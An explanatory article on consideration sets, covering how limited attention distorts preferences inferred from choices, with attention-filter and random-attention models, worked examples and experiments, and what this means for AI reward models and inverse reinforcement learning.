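# Inferring consideration sets from choices, and using them to learn what people value

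## What is a consideration set, and why does it matter for learning what people want?

A consideration set is the group of options a person weighs before making a choice. It is usually smaller than the menu, which is all the options available to that person on that occasion. Marketing researchers and economists study consideration sets because a choice shows only what someone prefers among the options they had in mind. This also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that use people's choices to learn which outcomes to pursue. A system that is wrong about which options a person weighed can therefore also be wrong about what the person wants.

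When someone searches the web for a hotel, the several hundred results are the menu. If they read only the first page, the ten hotels on it are their consideration set. Their preference is the order in which they would rank all the hotels if they knew them, and their choice is the one they book. If the hotel they would have liked best is on page four, they book a different one, even though they made no error among the ten they considered. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) use a search engine in *Revealed Attention* to make the same point, that a searcher may have a stable preference but apply it only to the part of the menu they noticed.

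This kind of narrowing is common. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, gathered figures from published studies and a database of market tests, and found average set sizes of roughly two to eight brands. For instance, the median shopper considered four of the more than 30 shampoos on sale. The figures mix several measures (those for tea and margarine count the brands people bought over a year or two, not the brands they considered on one trip), but all are small. Hauser and Wernerfelt also cite a 1978 analysis in which the consideration set accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in a choice model, and preferences among the brands in the set accounted for the other 22%. The exact split deserves little weight because it comes from a single analysis.

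### What a choice reveals

Economists usually infer preferences from choices by revealed preference, a rule that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Under this rule, a person who chooses x when y is also available prefers x to y. The rule depends on the assumption, often unstated, that the person considered y. The general version of this assumption, called full consideration, is that the consideration set is the whole menu. An analyst who applied the rule to the hotel search would conclude that the traveller turned down several hundred hotels, when the traveller turned down only nine.

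Without the premise, we can infer much less from a choice. Emenuga (2023), in *Filtering Down to Size*, points out that a chosen option must have been in the consideration set, while an unchosen one may or may not have been, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, gives the example of someone who is offered an apple and an orange and takes the orange. What this tells us about their preferences depends on whether they noticed the apple, but ordinary economic data record only that they took the orange. Caplin traces the worry to Block and Marschak, who in 1960 wanted to separate two reasons why a person might waver between two objects: trouble perceiving how they differ ("perceptibility") and liking them almost equally ("desirability").

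*Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) notes that attention alone can explain any pattern of choices, because a person may have seen only the option they chose. An analyst who wants to infer preferences from choices therefore has to assume something about attention. For example, Masatlioglu and colleagues assume an "attention filter", which means that removing an option the person wasn't considering doesn't change which options they consider.

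### From marketing to machine learning

The idea of a consideration set developed in marketing. In the early 1970s, companies often paid one to two million dollars to try a new product in a test market, and researchers began to build simulated stores as a cheaper substitute. According to *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009), they soon found that the average consumer considered only four of the 32 deodorants on the market. Their forecasts of market share were accurate only when the model of choice took the consideration set into account.

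The vocabulary took longer to settle. In 1969, Howard and Sheth wrote of an "evoked set", the brands a buyer considers for a purchase. Carson and Louviere (2014), in *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, credit Wright and Barbour with coining "consideration set" in 1977, and Masatlioglu and colleagues cite the same paper for the term. Usage was still so loose that Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1991), in *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice*, set out a series of nested sets. The awareness set holds the suitable options a person knows of, the consideration set holds those that come to mind on a given occasion, and the "choice set" holds those still in the running just before the decision. They noted that some authors used one name for the last two.

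Economists came to the subject through the theory of search. George Stigler showed in 1961 that a rational shopper stops before examining every brand because searching takes time and effort, and Hauser and Wernerfelt built their own model on his theory. Later researchers studied how to infer a set that can't be observed directly. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) traces one line of this work from Masatlioglu and colleagues to Manzini and Mariotti, who in 2014 gave each option a fixed consideration probability, the chance that it enters the set. The 2026 paper belongs to the study of rational inattention, in which the set results from how hard it is for a person to learn about the options.

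Reward learning, the part of machine learning that infers people's goals from their behaviour, was the last field to take up the question. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces one of its main methods, inverse reinforcement learning, to work by Russell in 1998 and by Ng and Russell in 2000. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare that method with the models economists fit to choices over time, and find that the two fields began separately but arrived at much the same formulas. These formulas require someone to supply a list of options.

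### How a learning system interprets a choice

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and engineers train or program an AI system to make the score as high as possible. In chess the rule is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The right rule is far from obvious for a robot that has to clean a table (an example Rawat and Rust borrow), and a badly written one can encourage behaviour nobody wanted.

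A reward model is a reward function learned from data about people's choices or judgments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement for chatbots, in which the reward model scores candidate answers to a question and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the reward model has learned something wrong about what people prefer, the language model is trained toward that mistake too.

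To get from choices to scores, a learning system also needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, which economists call logit choice. In the simple form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give for it, the chance that a person picks option c from a set C is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(x)), where the sum runs over every option x in C.

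Here r is the reward function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change the probabilities. Zeng and colleagues also describe an economic derivation of the two-option formula, in which the person adds a random error to each option's value and chooses the option with the higher total.

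The set C in the denominator is the assumed set, the options the learning system treats the person as having chosen from, whether or not they actually did. Researchers still commonly specify this set in advance. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the formula with a given choice set for both demonstrations and comparisons. Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation that the logit model they use for demonstrations assumes complete information about the menu.

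Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A trip record shows which road a driver took, but not which other roads the driver thought of. Jeon and colleagues call the option set in IRL implicit because the learner assumes that the person optimised over everything they could have done. They add that this is risky because the learner may have the set wrong.

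Learning from comparisons means fitting a reward model to people's judgments of which of two or more displayed options is better. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. With two options, the logit formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between their scores. The display makes the option set explicit, but it doesn't show how much attention the person paid to each option. Xing (2026) warns in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a near-even split of votes may mean that two answers are equally good, or that the difference between them is large but hard to spot.

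### A better option that looks worse

A small calculation shows how large an error can result from assuming the wrong consideration set. Suppose option B is worth 1 unit more to someone than option A, and β equals 1. The person always considers A but considers B only 30% of the time, regardless of how much they would like B.

When they consider both, the logit formula gives B a chance of e / (1 + e), or about 73.1%. The rest of the time they consider only A, so they choose it. Over many occasions, they therefore choose B about 22% of the time (0.3 × 0.731) and A about 78%.

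An analyst who assumes full consideration puts both options in the denominator of the logit formula for every choice. B's share of 22% then implies that the difference in value is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.219 / 0.781), or about −1.27. The analyst reports that B is worth 1.27 units less than A, when it is actually worth 1 unit more. An AI system that maximised the learned reward would keep supplying this person with A.

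Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. A million further choices would only fix the estimate more firmly at −1.27. Making B more attractive does not rescue the analyst either: B's share can never pass 30%, so the estimate can never rise above ln(0.3 / 0.7), about −0.85, however much the person would love B. With B worth 1 unit more than A, the sign comes out right only if the person considers B on more than about 68% of occasions. (Had they tended to overlook A instead, the error would have flattered B.)

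The trouble is that a 22% share fits many different stories about the same person:

| How often the person considers B | Value of B, relative to A, that yields a 22% share |
|---|---|
| 25% | +1.97 |
| 30% | +1.00 |
| 44% | about 0 |
| 60% | −0.55 |
| 100% | −1.27 |

Choices from this one menu fit every row equally well. To pick a row, an analyst needs something more, such as choices from other menus, a record of where the person looked, or an assumption about how attention works.

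### What a person could have done and what they weighed

An option may not be a real alternative for someone because they can't take it, or because they can take it but never think of it. Robotics papers often use "choice set" in both cases. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) defines the choice set as what the human could have done, yet its opening example is a shopper who overlooks a cheaper packet of peanuts that was available. Shocker and colleagues use the term more narrowly than either sense, for the options left just before a decision.

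Neither a sold-out hotel nor an unnoticed one belongs in the denominator of the logit formula, so the formula treats them alike. But an observer can check what was available, because a booking system records which hotels had rooms and an engineer can measure how far a person or a robot arm can reach. There is no such record of which options a person thought of. The difference also matters for helping people, since a traveller may be glad to hear about a hotel they missed on page four but gains nothing from hearing about one that is full.

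The terms menu, consideration set and assumed set refer to different sets. An engineer who lists everything a person could feasibly have done has described the menu. Using that list in the denominator reintroduces the assumption of full consideration, quite possibly without anyone deciding to make it.

### Three uses for an inferred set

Researchers infer consideration sets for different purposes, and a set that serves one of them may be no good for another.

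The most direct reason to infer consideration sets is to correct a biased estimate of preference. In the example of A and B, an analyst who knew when the person had considered B could keep those occasions and drop the rest. B would then win 73.1% of the time, and the estimate would be the correct +1. Analysts seldom know this, but they can treat the set as a hidden variable and average over the possibilities, an approach that *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) credits to Manski in 1977. The computation grows quickly, because n options have 2ⁿ possible subsets, or more than a million for 20 options.

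An inferred set can also supply the alternatives to compare a choice against. Calculating the denominator requires a list of alternatives, and a drive across a city has too many possible routes to list them all. The same 2026 paper describes studies that build the list from the past choices of the traveller or of similar travellers, and it presents its own version of this method as valid whatever process formed the real consideration set. The list doesn't have to match what anyone actually considered, as long as the comparison leads to the right preferences. But Carson and Louviere warn that a list of past purchases leaves out products the person may well have considered and rejected, and that this biases the estimates unless the model also accounts for how products got onto the list.

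The boldest use treats membership in the set as a sign of value, because someone who bothered to consider a thing probably expected to like it. Hauser and Wernerfelt's model lends this some support, since a consumer in it adds a brand only when the expected gain from having one more to choose from exceeds the effort of thinking about it. Carson and Louviere similarly model a product as staying out when its perceived value falls below a cutoff. If sets form this way, the A and B example is wrong to assume that attention has nothing to do with liking, and an option's absence from the set is some evidence that the person values it less.

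Including an option in a consideration set, or excluding it, can be weak evidence of how much a person values it. Hauser and Wernerfelt give the example of retsina, a resin-flavored Greek wine, which a person may consider because it suits a Greek dinner even though they would not want it on most evenings. For exclusion, Hauser and colleagues report that in 2008 Buick tied with Lexus at the top of a dependability ranking, while almost two-thirds of Californian consumers rejected cars from General Motors, which makes Buicks, without evaluating them. A reward model that scored those cars low because of such rejections would have reflected their reputation rather than how much the buyers would have liked them.

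## Can preferences be recovered from choices when the consideration set is hidden?

They can in part, but only with an assumption about how attention works. Without one, any ranking of the options fits the choices, even the exact reverse of the person's own, because the person may have noticed only what they took. Masatlioglu and colleagues credit this point to Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics. More choices don't help, since the same story covers them too. (Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar impossibility result, about separating a person's goals from their way of choosing.)

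The question is how little an analyst can assume about attention and still learn something.

### The attention filter

The attention filter is a deliberately weak assumption. Write S for a menu, Γ(S) for the person's consideration set on that menu, and S∖x for the menu with option x taken away. Γ is an attention filter if

Γ(S∖x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

This condition links the consideration sets on different menus without specifying how the person forms any of them. Masatlioglu and colleagues give two reasons to expect it. First, a shopper who is unaware of a computer cannot react when it sells out. Second, the condition also holds for someone who deliberately decides what to look at. If they consider only a and b out of a, b, c and d, and d sells out, they have no new reason to look at c, because they could have done so before. Several common rules of thumb also satisfy the condition,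 such as looking only at the three cheapest suppliers, at the first page of search results, or at the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient car.

Some plausible behavior fails the test. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) point out in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* that a person may skip options only because the menu is too long. Removing one skipped option can then make the menu short enough to read properly, so the consideration set grows. Economists model that case with a different condition, a "competition filter", under which an option noticed in a larger menu is also noticed in any smaller menu that contains it.

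With an attention filter, a change in someone's choice can reveal a preference. Suppose a person takes x from a menu that includes y, but takes something other than x when y is removed. Their consideration set must have changed, because otherwise x would still be the best option in it. Removing y can change the set only if y was in it. So the person considered y and took x anyway, which means they prefer x to y. In ordinary revealed preference, the first choice alone is enough to draw this conclusion, and the switch counts as a sign of irrationality.

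Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the choices reveal no preferences beyond these inferences and those that follow from chaining them together (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z). They count a preference as revealed only if it holds in every combination of a ranking and an attention filter that fits the data.

A second theorem shows when choices reveal what the person considered. If the choices reveal that x is better than whatever the person took from S, then the person did not consider x at S. If removing x from S changes the choice, then they did consider it. The same evidence from another menu can also show that they considered x at S, as long as the two menus differ only in options that rank above the option taken. The person must have missed those options, so adding or removing them makes no difference. A company with an unpopular product could use such results to learn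 whether customers dislike it or haven't seen it.

The model can also fail a test, which matters given how much it permits. The standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), requires every group of options to have a best member. Whenever that member is on the menu and the person takes something from the group, they must take that member. The weaker version, WARP with limited attention, requires this only on menus where removing the best member would change the choice, which is evidence that the person considered it. Choices satisfy the weaker axiom exactly when the inferred preferences never run in a circle. Here is a set of choices that fails:

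- The person takes z from {y, z, t}, but y once t has gone, so z beats t.
- They take t from {x, y, t}, but x once y has gone, so t beats y.
- They take y from {s, y, z}, but s once z has gone, so y beats z.

No ranking can satisfy all three, whatever the person noticed.

### One cycle, several explanations

Suppose someone takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z}, and x when all three are available. The choices between pairs go round in a circle, so under full consideration no ranking fits them. Masatlioglu and colleagues show two ways in which limited attention could produce them:

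| Ranking, best first | Considered at {x, y, z} | At {x, y} | At {y, z} | At {x, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, x, y | x, y | x, y | y | x, z |
| x, y, z | x, y, z | x, y | y, z | z |

In the first explanation, z is the person's favorite, but they miss it whenever y is available. In the second, z is their least favorite, and they choose it from {x, z} only because they don't notice x. In both, the person prefers x to y and considers them both when all three options are available. The removal argument gives the same result, because taking y away from the full menu changes the choice from x to z, so the person considered y and likes it less than x.

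Akgün and Gerasimou had a computer list every explanation of these four choices and found 11. The ranking is x > y > z in six of them, x > z > y in three, and z > x > y in two, so z could be first, second or last. The person has already chosen from every possible menu of two or three options, so even unlimited data of this kind would not settle the ranking. Economists would say that the model does not identify it. Someone fitting a reward model to this person would know that x should score above y, but not whether z should get the highest score or the lowest.

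The same reasoning can sometimes show that a person's favorite option is one that loses every pairwise choice. Suppose instead that the person takes z from the full menu, x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, and y from {y, z}. A tally of the pairs puts z last, since it loses both times. But removing either x or y from the full menu changes the choice away from z, so z must be the best of the three. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that z may be hard to find and the person may search properly only when x and y are both available and hard to choose between.

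### The supermarket with two aisles

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel objected to this way of working, arguing that we can judge what is good for someone without explaining their behavior. Their criterion uses only the person's choices. It counts y as better for a person than x if they sometimes take y when x is available and never take x when y is available. The approach is "model-free" because it assumes nothing about how people choose, and it sounds very cautious.

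Masatlioglu and colleagues built an example in which it gives the wrong answer. A supermarket sells x, y, z and t in two aisles, each with room for two products. It fills the first aisle before the second. Products x and y come in big boxes and can't share an aisle. The shop puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them, and puts t there only if space remains after it has placed everything else. One customer ranks the products t, x, z, y, from best to worst, but visits only the first aisle.

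This customer never takes x while y is in stock, because y keeps x out of the first aisle. When x and y are the only products, the customer takes y. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion therefore ranks y above x, although the customer prefers x.

The removal argument ranks this pair correctly. With everything in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the customer takes z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and the customer takes x. The choice changed when y sold out, so z is better than y. If z then sells out too, t moves in next to x and the customer takes t. The choice changed again, so x is better than z, and therefore better than y.

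The method can't rank t, the customer's actual favorite, because no removal from any menu the shop could offer places t above or below another item. A policy based on the revealed ranking would avoid the mistake about x and y, but it wouldn't identify t as the best item to offer.

The example shows that a model-free rule can infer the opposite of someone's real preference, even when the person chooses sensibly among the things they see. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the correct answer depends on knowing that the customer's attention works like a filter. Bernheim and Rangel had also allowed for an exception in a 2007 paper, where they wrote that if we know a person believes they are choosing from a different set than the real one, we should take that into account. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, but the exception is useful only to an analyst who already knows what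 the person noticed, and analysts usually don't.

Defenders of model-free methods can fairly reply that a wrong model of attention can also lead to wrong conclusions about preferences. If the customer skipped the second aisle because they dislike what the shop usually puts there, their inattention partly reflects their preferences. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that an analyst might want to count it as a preference, but say that doing so requires a more specific model of how the consideration set forms. They also suggest first working out what the removal argument reveals about preferences, then using a model-free method only to fill in the gaps. In the supermarket example, this would at least preserve the ranking of x over y.

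### What caution costs

The removal argument applies only when someone's choice changes after an option they didn't choose is removed, and many people's choices never change in this way. If someone's choices are perfectly consistent, they may have considered every option and followed a stable ranking, or they may have noticed only the option they chose each time. The model allows both explanations, so we can't use it to infer anything about their preferences, even though consistent choosers' preferences look the easiest to infer.

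Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, measured how much this matters using an experiment in which 113 students at Waseda University in Japan chose between payment plans. Each of the ten plans paid 2,400 yen in total, divided in different ways over one, three and five months. Every student chose from 20 menus of two to eight plans. For 63% of the students, the basic limited-attention model revealed no preferences. About half of these students made fully consistent choices. The others were inconsistent, but not in the pattern that the removal argument needs.

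Freer and Nosratabadi's remedy is an "attention floor", a minimum number of options that the person considers before choosing. With a floor of two, the person makes at least one comparison. Take someone who chooses x from {x, z}, x from {x, y, w}, and y from {y, w}. These choices are consistent, so under the basic model they reveal nothing about the person's preferences. With a floor of two, the choices from pairs show that x beats z and y beats w. The choice from {x, y, w} shows that x beats at least one of y and w. If x beats y, it also beats w, because y beats w. So x beats w in either case, and since it also beats z, it is the best or second-best of the four options.

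The table below shows the results for the students. The third column gives the share of simulated people choosing uniformly at random whose choices also fit each version. The last column gives the average number of pairs of plans, out of 45, that each version ranks for the students whose choices fit it.

| Minimum number considered | Students who fit | Random choosers who fit | Share of pairs ranked |
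|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic model) | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| 8 (full consideration) | 34% | 0% | 63% |

Moving from one to two barely worsens the fit and raises the share of pairs ranked from 1% to 20%, a large gain for such a small assumption. The share under full consideration is 63%, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The 63% comes only from the third of students whose choices were fully consistent, while the 20% comes from nearly everyone.

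The assumption that people consider at least two options seems safe for a student looking at a short list of payment plans in a laboratory. It is less safe for a driver who takes the usual road home, or a shopper who buys the same shampoo again without looking at the shelf. If such a person considers only one option, making this assumption means mistaking habit for preference. The good fit doesn't show that the assumption is true, since 46% of random choosers also fit.

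Masatlioglu and colleagues had already noted that if a person always considers at least two options, their choices from every pair reveal their complete ranking, because they must consider both options in each pair. Under that assumption, the cycle of x, y and z would refute the model. But ten options make 45 pairs and 1,013 menus of two or more options, and few real data sets come close to covering them.

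Akgün and Gerasimou found similar problems in two online experiments with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In the first, 277 people chose between knitted dresses, from every possible menu of two, three or four. In the second, 336 people chose between five ponchos, from 16 of the 26 possible menus. Most people in the first experiment, and half in the second, were perfectly consistent. Among the rest, the basic limited-attention model fitted 91.5% in the dress experiment and everyone in the poncho experiment. But it also fitted 37% of random choosers in the first experiment and all of them in the second, so its perfect fit in the poncho experiment is no evidence for the model.

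The model also allowed too many explanations of each person's choices. In the dress experiment, people whose choices fit the model had an average of 1,932 compatible explanations, each combining a ranking with an attention filter. Akgün and Gerasimou then kept only the explanations with the largest consideration sets for each ranking, which reduced the average to eight without ruling out any ranking. For two people, only one explanation remained, so the method sometimes recovers a complete preference.

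They compared this with the simpler idea that these people have a stable ranking, consider every option and occasionally make a mistake. Changing one or two choices was almost always enough to make a person consistent, and usually only one ranking fit their choices that closely. By their test, this fit was better than random choice would plausibly produce for 68% of the inconsistent people in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment. No limited-attention fit passed the same test.

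This is a serious argument for treating people as noisy maximizers, as the logit formula does. But a single answer can be wrong. The analyst in the example of options A and B also got one precise number, and it had the wrong sign. Neither experiment recorded what people liked best or which options they had looked at, so we can't tell whether the simpler model's answer matches their preferences.

### Other models that fit the same choices

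Limited attention may be the wrong explanation for a person's choices even when it fits them perfectly. In *Limited attention and models of choice*, Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) prove that several well-known theories of choice, most of which don't involve attention, each produce exactly the same choices as some special case of the attention-filter model. One is shortlisting, in which a person first eliminates options by one criterion and then picks the best of the rest by another. Others describe people for whom resisting temptation takes effort, people whose tastes depend on the most conspicuous item, and people who go down a list comparing each item with the winner so far. Even fully rational choices fit a version of the model in which the person overlooks some options. Their earlier paper, *From bounded rationality to limited consideration* (2023), shows that 12 published models of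 choice, including rational choice, all count as limited consideration in a looser sense.

Part of the reason is that the attention-filter model rules out little when there are few options. It can explain any set of choices over three options. With four, it can explain 324 of the 864 possible patterns, or 37.5% (counting patterns that differ only in the names of the options as one). This matches the share of random choosers who passed in the dress experiment.

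The theories differ in what they take a change of mind to mean. The cycle from earlier, in which removing y changes the choice from x to z, is consistent with several of them, and applying Carpentiere and Petralia's results to it gives these readings:

| Theory | Why removing y matters | What follows about the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention, any filter | The person had considered y | x is above y, and z could be anywhere |
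| Shortlisting | y had eliminated z at the first stage | z, then x, then y |
| Attention drawn by extreme items | y was the worst item, and stood out | y is last, and the order of x and z is open |
| Items competing for attention | y had affected whether x or z was noticed | x is first, and the order of y and z is open |

An assistant built on the shortlisting theory would bring this person z, and one built on the last theory would bring them x. We can't tell from the four choices which is correct.

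More options help separate some of the theories. Carpentiere and Petralia give examples with four or five options that fit only one of the special cases. But no number of choices can separate a theory from its attention-based twin, because the two predict the same choice from every menu. For example, the list theory's twin is in the last row of the table, and any order that works as the list in one theory works as the preference in the other. The same order can therefore represent when a person reaches each item or how much they like it, and a reward model should learn only how much they like it.

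Carpentiere and Petralia are more hopeful. They find that for each theory and its twin, at least one preference fits both, so an analyst who uses the attention version doesn't have to contradict the other. That is reassuring if the aim is to describe behavior consistently, but less so for finding out what someone wants, since a preference that fits both theories may still not be the person's own.

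Economists have tried to recover more of people's preferences by modeling consideration as random and studying how often people choose each option. In simulations of one such model, *Revealed Attentional Interference* recovers a substantial part of the preference ranking from limited data. Masatlioglu and colleagues also recommend using evidence other than choices, such as eye-tracking or the browsing records of online shops. Even one such observation can settle a ranking. If we knew that the person in the cycle had considered x before taking z from {x, z}, then z would be above x, and the ranking would have to be z, x, y.

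Even if we can see which options a person looks at, we need to know what looking means. Suppose an eye-tracker shows that the person looked at z before choosing x from the full menu. If looking counts as considering, they prefer x to z. But someone who chooses from a shortlist looks at every option while making it, and might have liked z best but left it off because y was on the menu.

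## How are consideration probabilities estimated from choice frequencies?

A person who faces the same menu many times often chooses different things from it. If their preferences are stable, the variation may come from what they notice on each occasion, so the frequency of each choice carries information about both preferences and attention. Economists usually start from a formula that goes back to Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*:

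P(i) = Σ Q(C) · P(i | C), where the sum runs over every set C that the person might consider.

Here Q(C) is the chance that C is the consideration set, and P(i | C) is the chance that the person picks option i from it. This formula gives B's 22% share in the example with options A and B.

An analyst observes only the share on the left-hand side, and many combinations of Q and P fit the same share. To separate Q from P, economists look for something that changes one part of the formula in a known way, such as a product selling out or a price rising. Without such a change, they work out a range of possible answers.

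### Removing options from the menu

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person considers each option with a fixed probability, regardless of what else is on the menu or what else they consider. The person then chooses the best option they considered, or nothing if they considered none, like a shopper who leaves without buying or a citizen who doesn't vote. The probability of choosing an option is therefore the probability of considering it multiplied by the probability of not considering any option the person prefers to it.

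Suppose someone prefers x to y, but considers x only 30% of the time and y 90% of the time. They take x whenever they consider it, which is 30% of occasions. They take y when they consider it and miss x (0.9 × 0.7 = 63%), and they take nothing when they miss both (0.1 × 0.7 = 7%). An analyst who also sees them choose when one of the options is missing will find these frequencies:

| Menu | Takes x | Takes y | Takes neither |
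|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| y only | – | 90% | 10% |
| x only | 30% | – | 70% |

Removing x raises y's share from 63% to 90%, because the person sometimes considered both and chose x. Removing y leaves x's share at 30%, because the person never chose y when they also considered x. So the person prefers x to y, even though they choose y more than twice as often when both are available.

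An analyst can calculate the consideration probabilities from the "neither" column. Adding x to a menu of y alone cuts the chance of taking nothing from 10% to 7%, a ratio of 0.7, so the person must miss x 70% of the time and consider it 30% of the time. Adding y to a menu of x alone cuts that chance from 70% to 7%, a ratio of 0.1, so they consider y 90% of the time. If the analyst sees only pairs, three options are enough. To get the chance of missing x, Manzini and Mariotti multiply the "neither" shares of the two pairs that contain x, divide by the share for the pair that doesn't, and take the square root.

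A logit analyst who assumed full consideration would score y above x by ln(63/30), or about 0.74. Under logit, the remaining choices keep their proportions when an option sells out. If x sells out, the model predicts that y's share will be 63/(63 + 7), or 90%, which is correct. If y sells out, it predicts that x's share will rise to 30/(30 + 7), or 81%, but x stays at 30%. An analyst who had only seen x sell out would wrongly conclude that the logit model was correct.

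Adding an option can even reverse which of the other two is chosen more often. Suppose a new option z ranks between x and y, and the person considers it 90% of the time. They still take x 30% of the time, but they now take z 63% of the time and y only 6.3%. Someone who compared x with y by counting choices would conclude that y is far better before z is added and that x is far better afterward, although the person's preferences and attention have stayed the same.

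Frequencies can also show whether z ranks above or below x in the cycle of choices that had 11 explanations. If the person's choices vary in the way this model assumes, the analyst can compare how often they choose x from {x, y} and from {x, y, z}. Adding z makes them choose x less often if z is better than x, and makes no difference if x is better.

### What the fixed-probability model leaves open

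The calculation requires data that include the occasions when the person takes nothing. A shop's sales records often omit these because they list only purchases. Manzini and Mariotti describe a version of the model without this outcome, in which a person who misses everything looks again until they notice something. With only two options, the analyst cannot recover the ranking from this version. In the example, x and y would have shares of about 32% and 68%. The true account fits those shares, but so does one in which y is better and the person considers each option about half the time.

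The model also depends on the consideration probabilities staying fixed across menus. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if these probabilities can change from menu to menu, any ranking fits any set of frequencies in which every option has some chance of being chosen. To defend their assumption, they cite an earlier study of brands that found little correlation between whether people consider one brand and whether they consider another. That is encouraging for groceries, but it is weak evidence about search pages, where adding one result pushes another off the screen.

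Even perfect choice data would leave two interpretations of the 30%. The person may overlook x most of the time, or they may see it every time and be in the mood for it only 30% of the time. Manzini and Mariotti point out that the difference would show if a restaurant served the wrong dish. A diner who had overlooked a better dish would be pleased to get it, and one who wasn't in the mood for it would be annoyed. An assistant that learned only from this person's choices couldn't tell whether bringing them x more often would please or annoy them.

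### A weaker condition on attention

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, avoid fixed probabilities altogether. They write μ(T | S) for the chance that someone facing menu S considers exactly the set T, and assume only that

μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S∖y) whenever y is not in T.

Under monotonic attention, removing an option from the menu can't reduce the probability of a consideration set that doesn't include it. The intuition is that possible sets compete for a person's attention, so each remaining set is at least as likely when there are fewer of them. Attention filters and fixed consideration probabilities both satisfy this condition.

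The condition supports a version of the removal argument for frequencies. If the person chooses x less often after y is removed, they prefer x to y. Suppose they sometimes chose x from the full menu without considering y. Each consideration set they used on those occasions is at least as likely to arise after y is removed, and they would still choose x from it. Those occasions therefore can't explain a fall in x's share, so if the share falls, the person must sometimes have considered y and still chosen x.

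Cattaneo and colleagues prove that, as with attention filters, choices reveal only these comparisons and the ones that follow by chaining them together, and that choices fit the model exactly when the comparisons contain no cycles. Random choices can sometimes reveal a complete ranking of three options, which is impossible under an attention filter when the person always makes the same choice from the same menu. But if removing one option never lowers another's share, as in the example with 30% and 90%, choices reveal nothing about preferences under the random attention model. Those figures determine everything in the fixed-probability model, but in the random attention model they don't even reveal how x ranks against y.

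Cattaneo and colleagues give an example in which this caution prevents a wrong ranking. An online shopper prefers z to x and x to y. She does half her searching on a tablet, where her search engine shows only two results and lists y first, then x, then z. When all three are in stock, she sees y and x and chooses x. If y sells out, she sees x and z and chooses z. Across all her searches, including those on other devices and a second search engine, x's share of her choices falls from 50% to 15% when y sells out. Under the random attention model, her choices correctly reveal that she prefers x to y, but they don't reveal where z ranks. A more specific model, by the economists Brady and Rehbeck, gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight. It fits all her choices exactly but ranks z last, although z is her favorite.

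*Revealed Attentional Interference* uses records of what a shop or website displayed, along with people's choices. In its model, the display enters a person's consideration set with some fixed probability, and otherwise they consider whatever they would have considered without it. If nothing restricts what they would otherwise consider, choices can put only an upper limit on this probability and can never rule out that it is zero. For example, if every display includes the person's favorite and they choose it 10% of the time, the display enters their consideration set at most 10% of the time.

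Assuming that the person's own attention is monotonic can also give a lower limit on how often the display affects what they consider. Suppose x is better than y, and y's share falls by 10 percentage points when x is removed. The person's own attention can't cause that fall, so the display must have. If y's share would have fallen by 40 points for someone who considered only what was on display, then the display affects what the person considers at least a quarter of the time, assuming that when it does, it replaces whatever they had in mind. In simulations with five options, the method recovered between five and seven of the ten pairwise preferences on average. The model itself generated the simulated choices, so the results show how much the method can learn when its assumptions hold, not whether people fit them.

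### Who gets to see which menu

Cattaneo and colleagues assume a single ranking, so their model suits one person observed many times or a group with the same tastes. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, extend it to people with different preferences, which may be related to what they notice. They also assume that the mix of preferences is the same for every menu. Any choices are compatible with either this assumption or the original model's assumption about attention alone, but some choices would contradict the two together.

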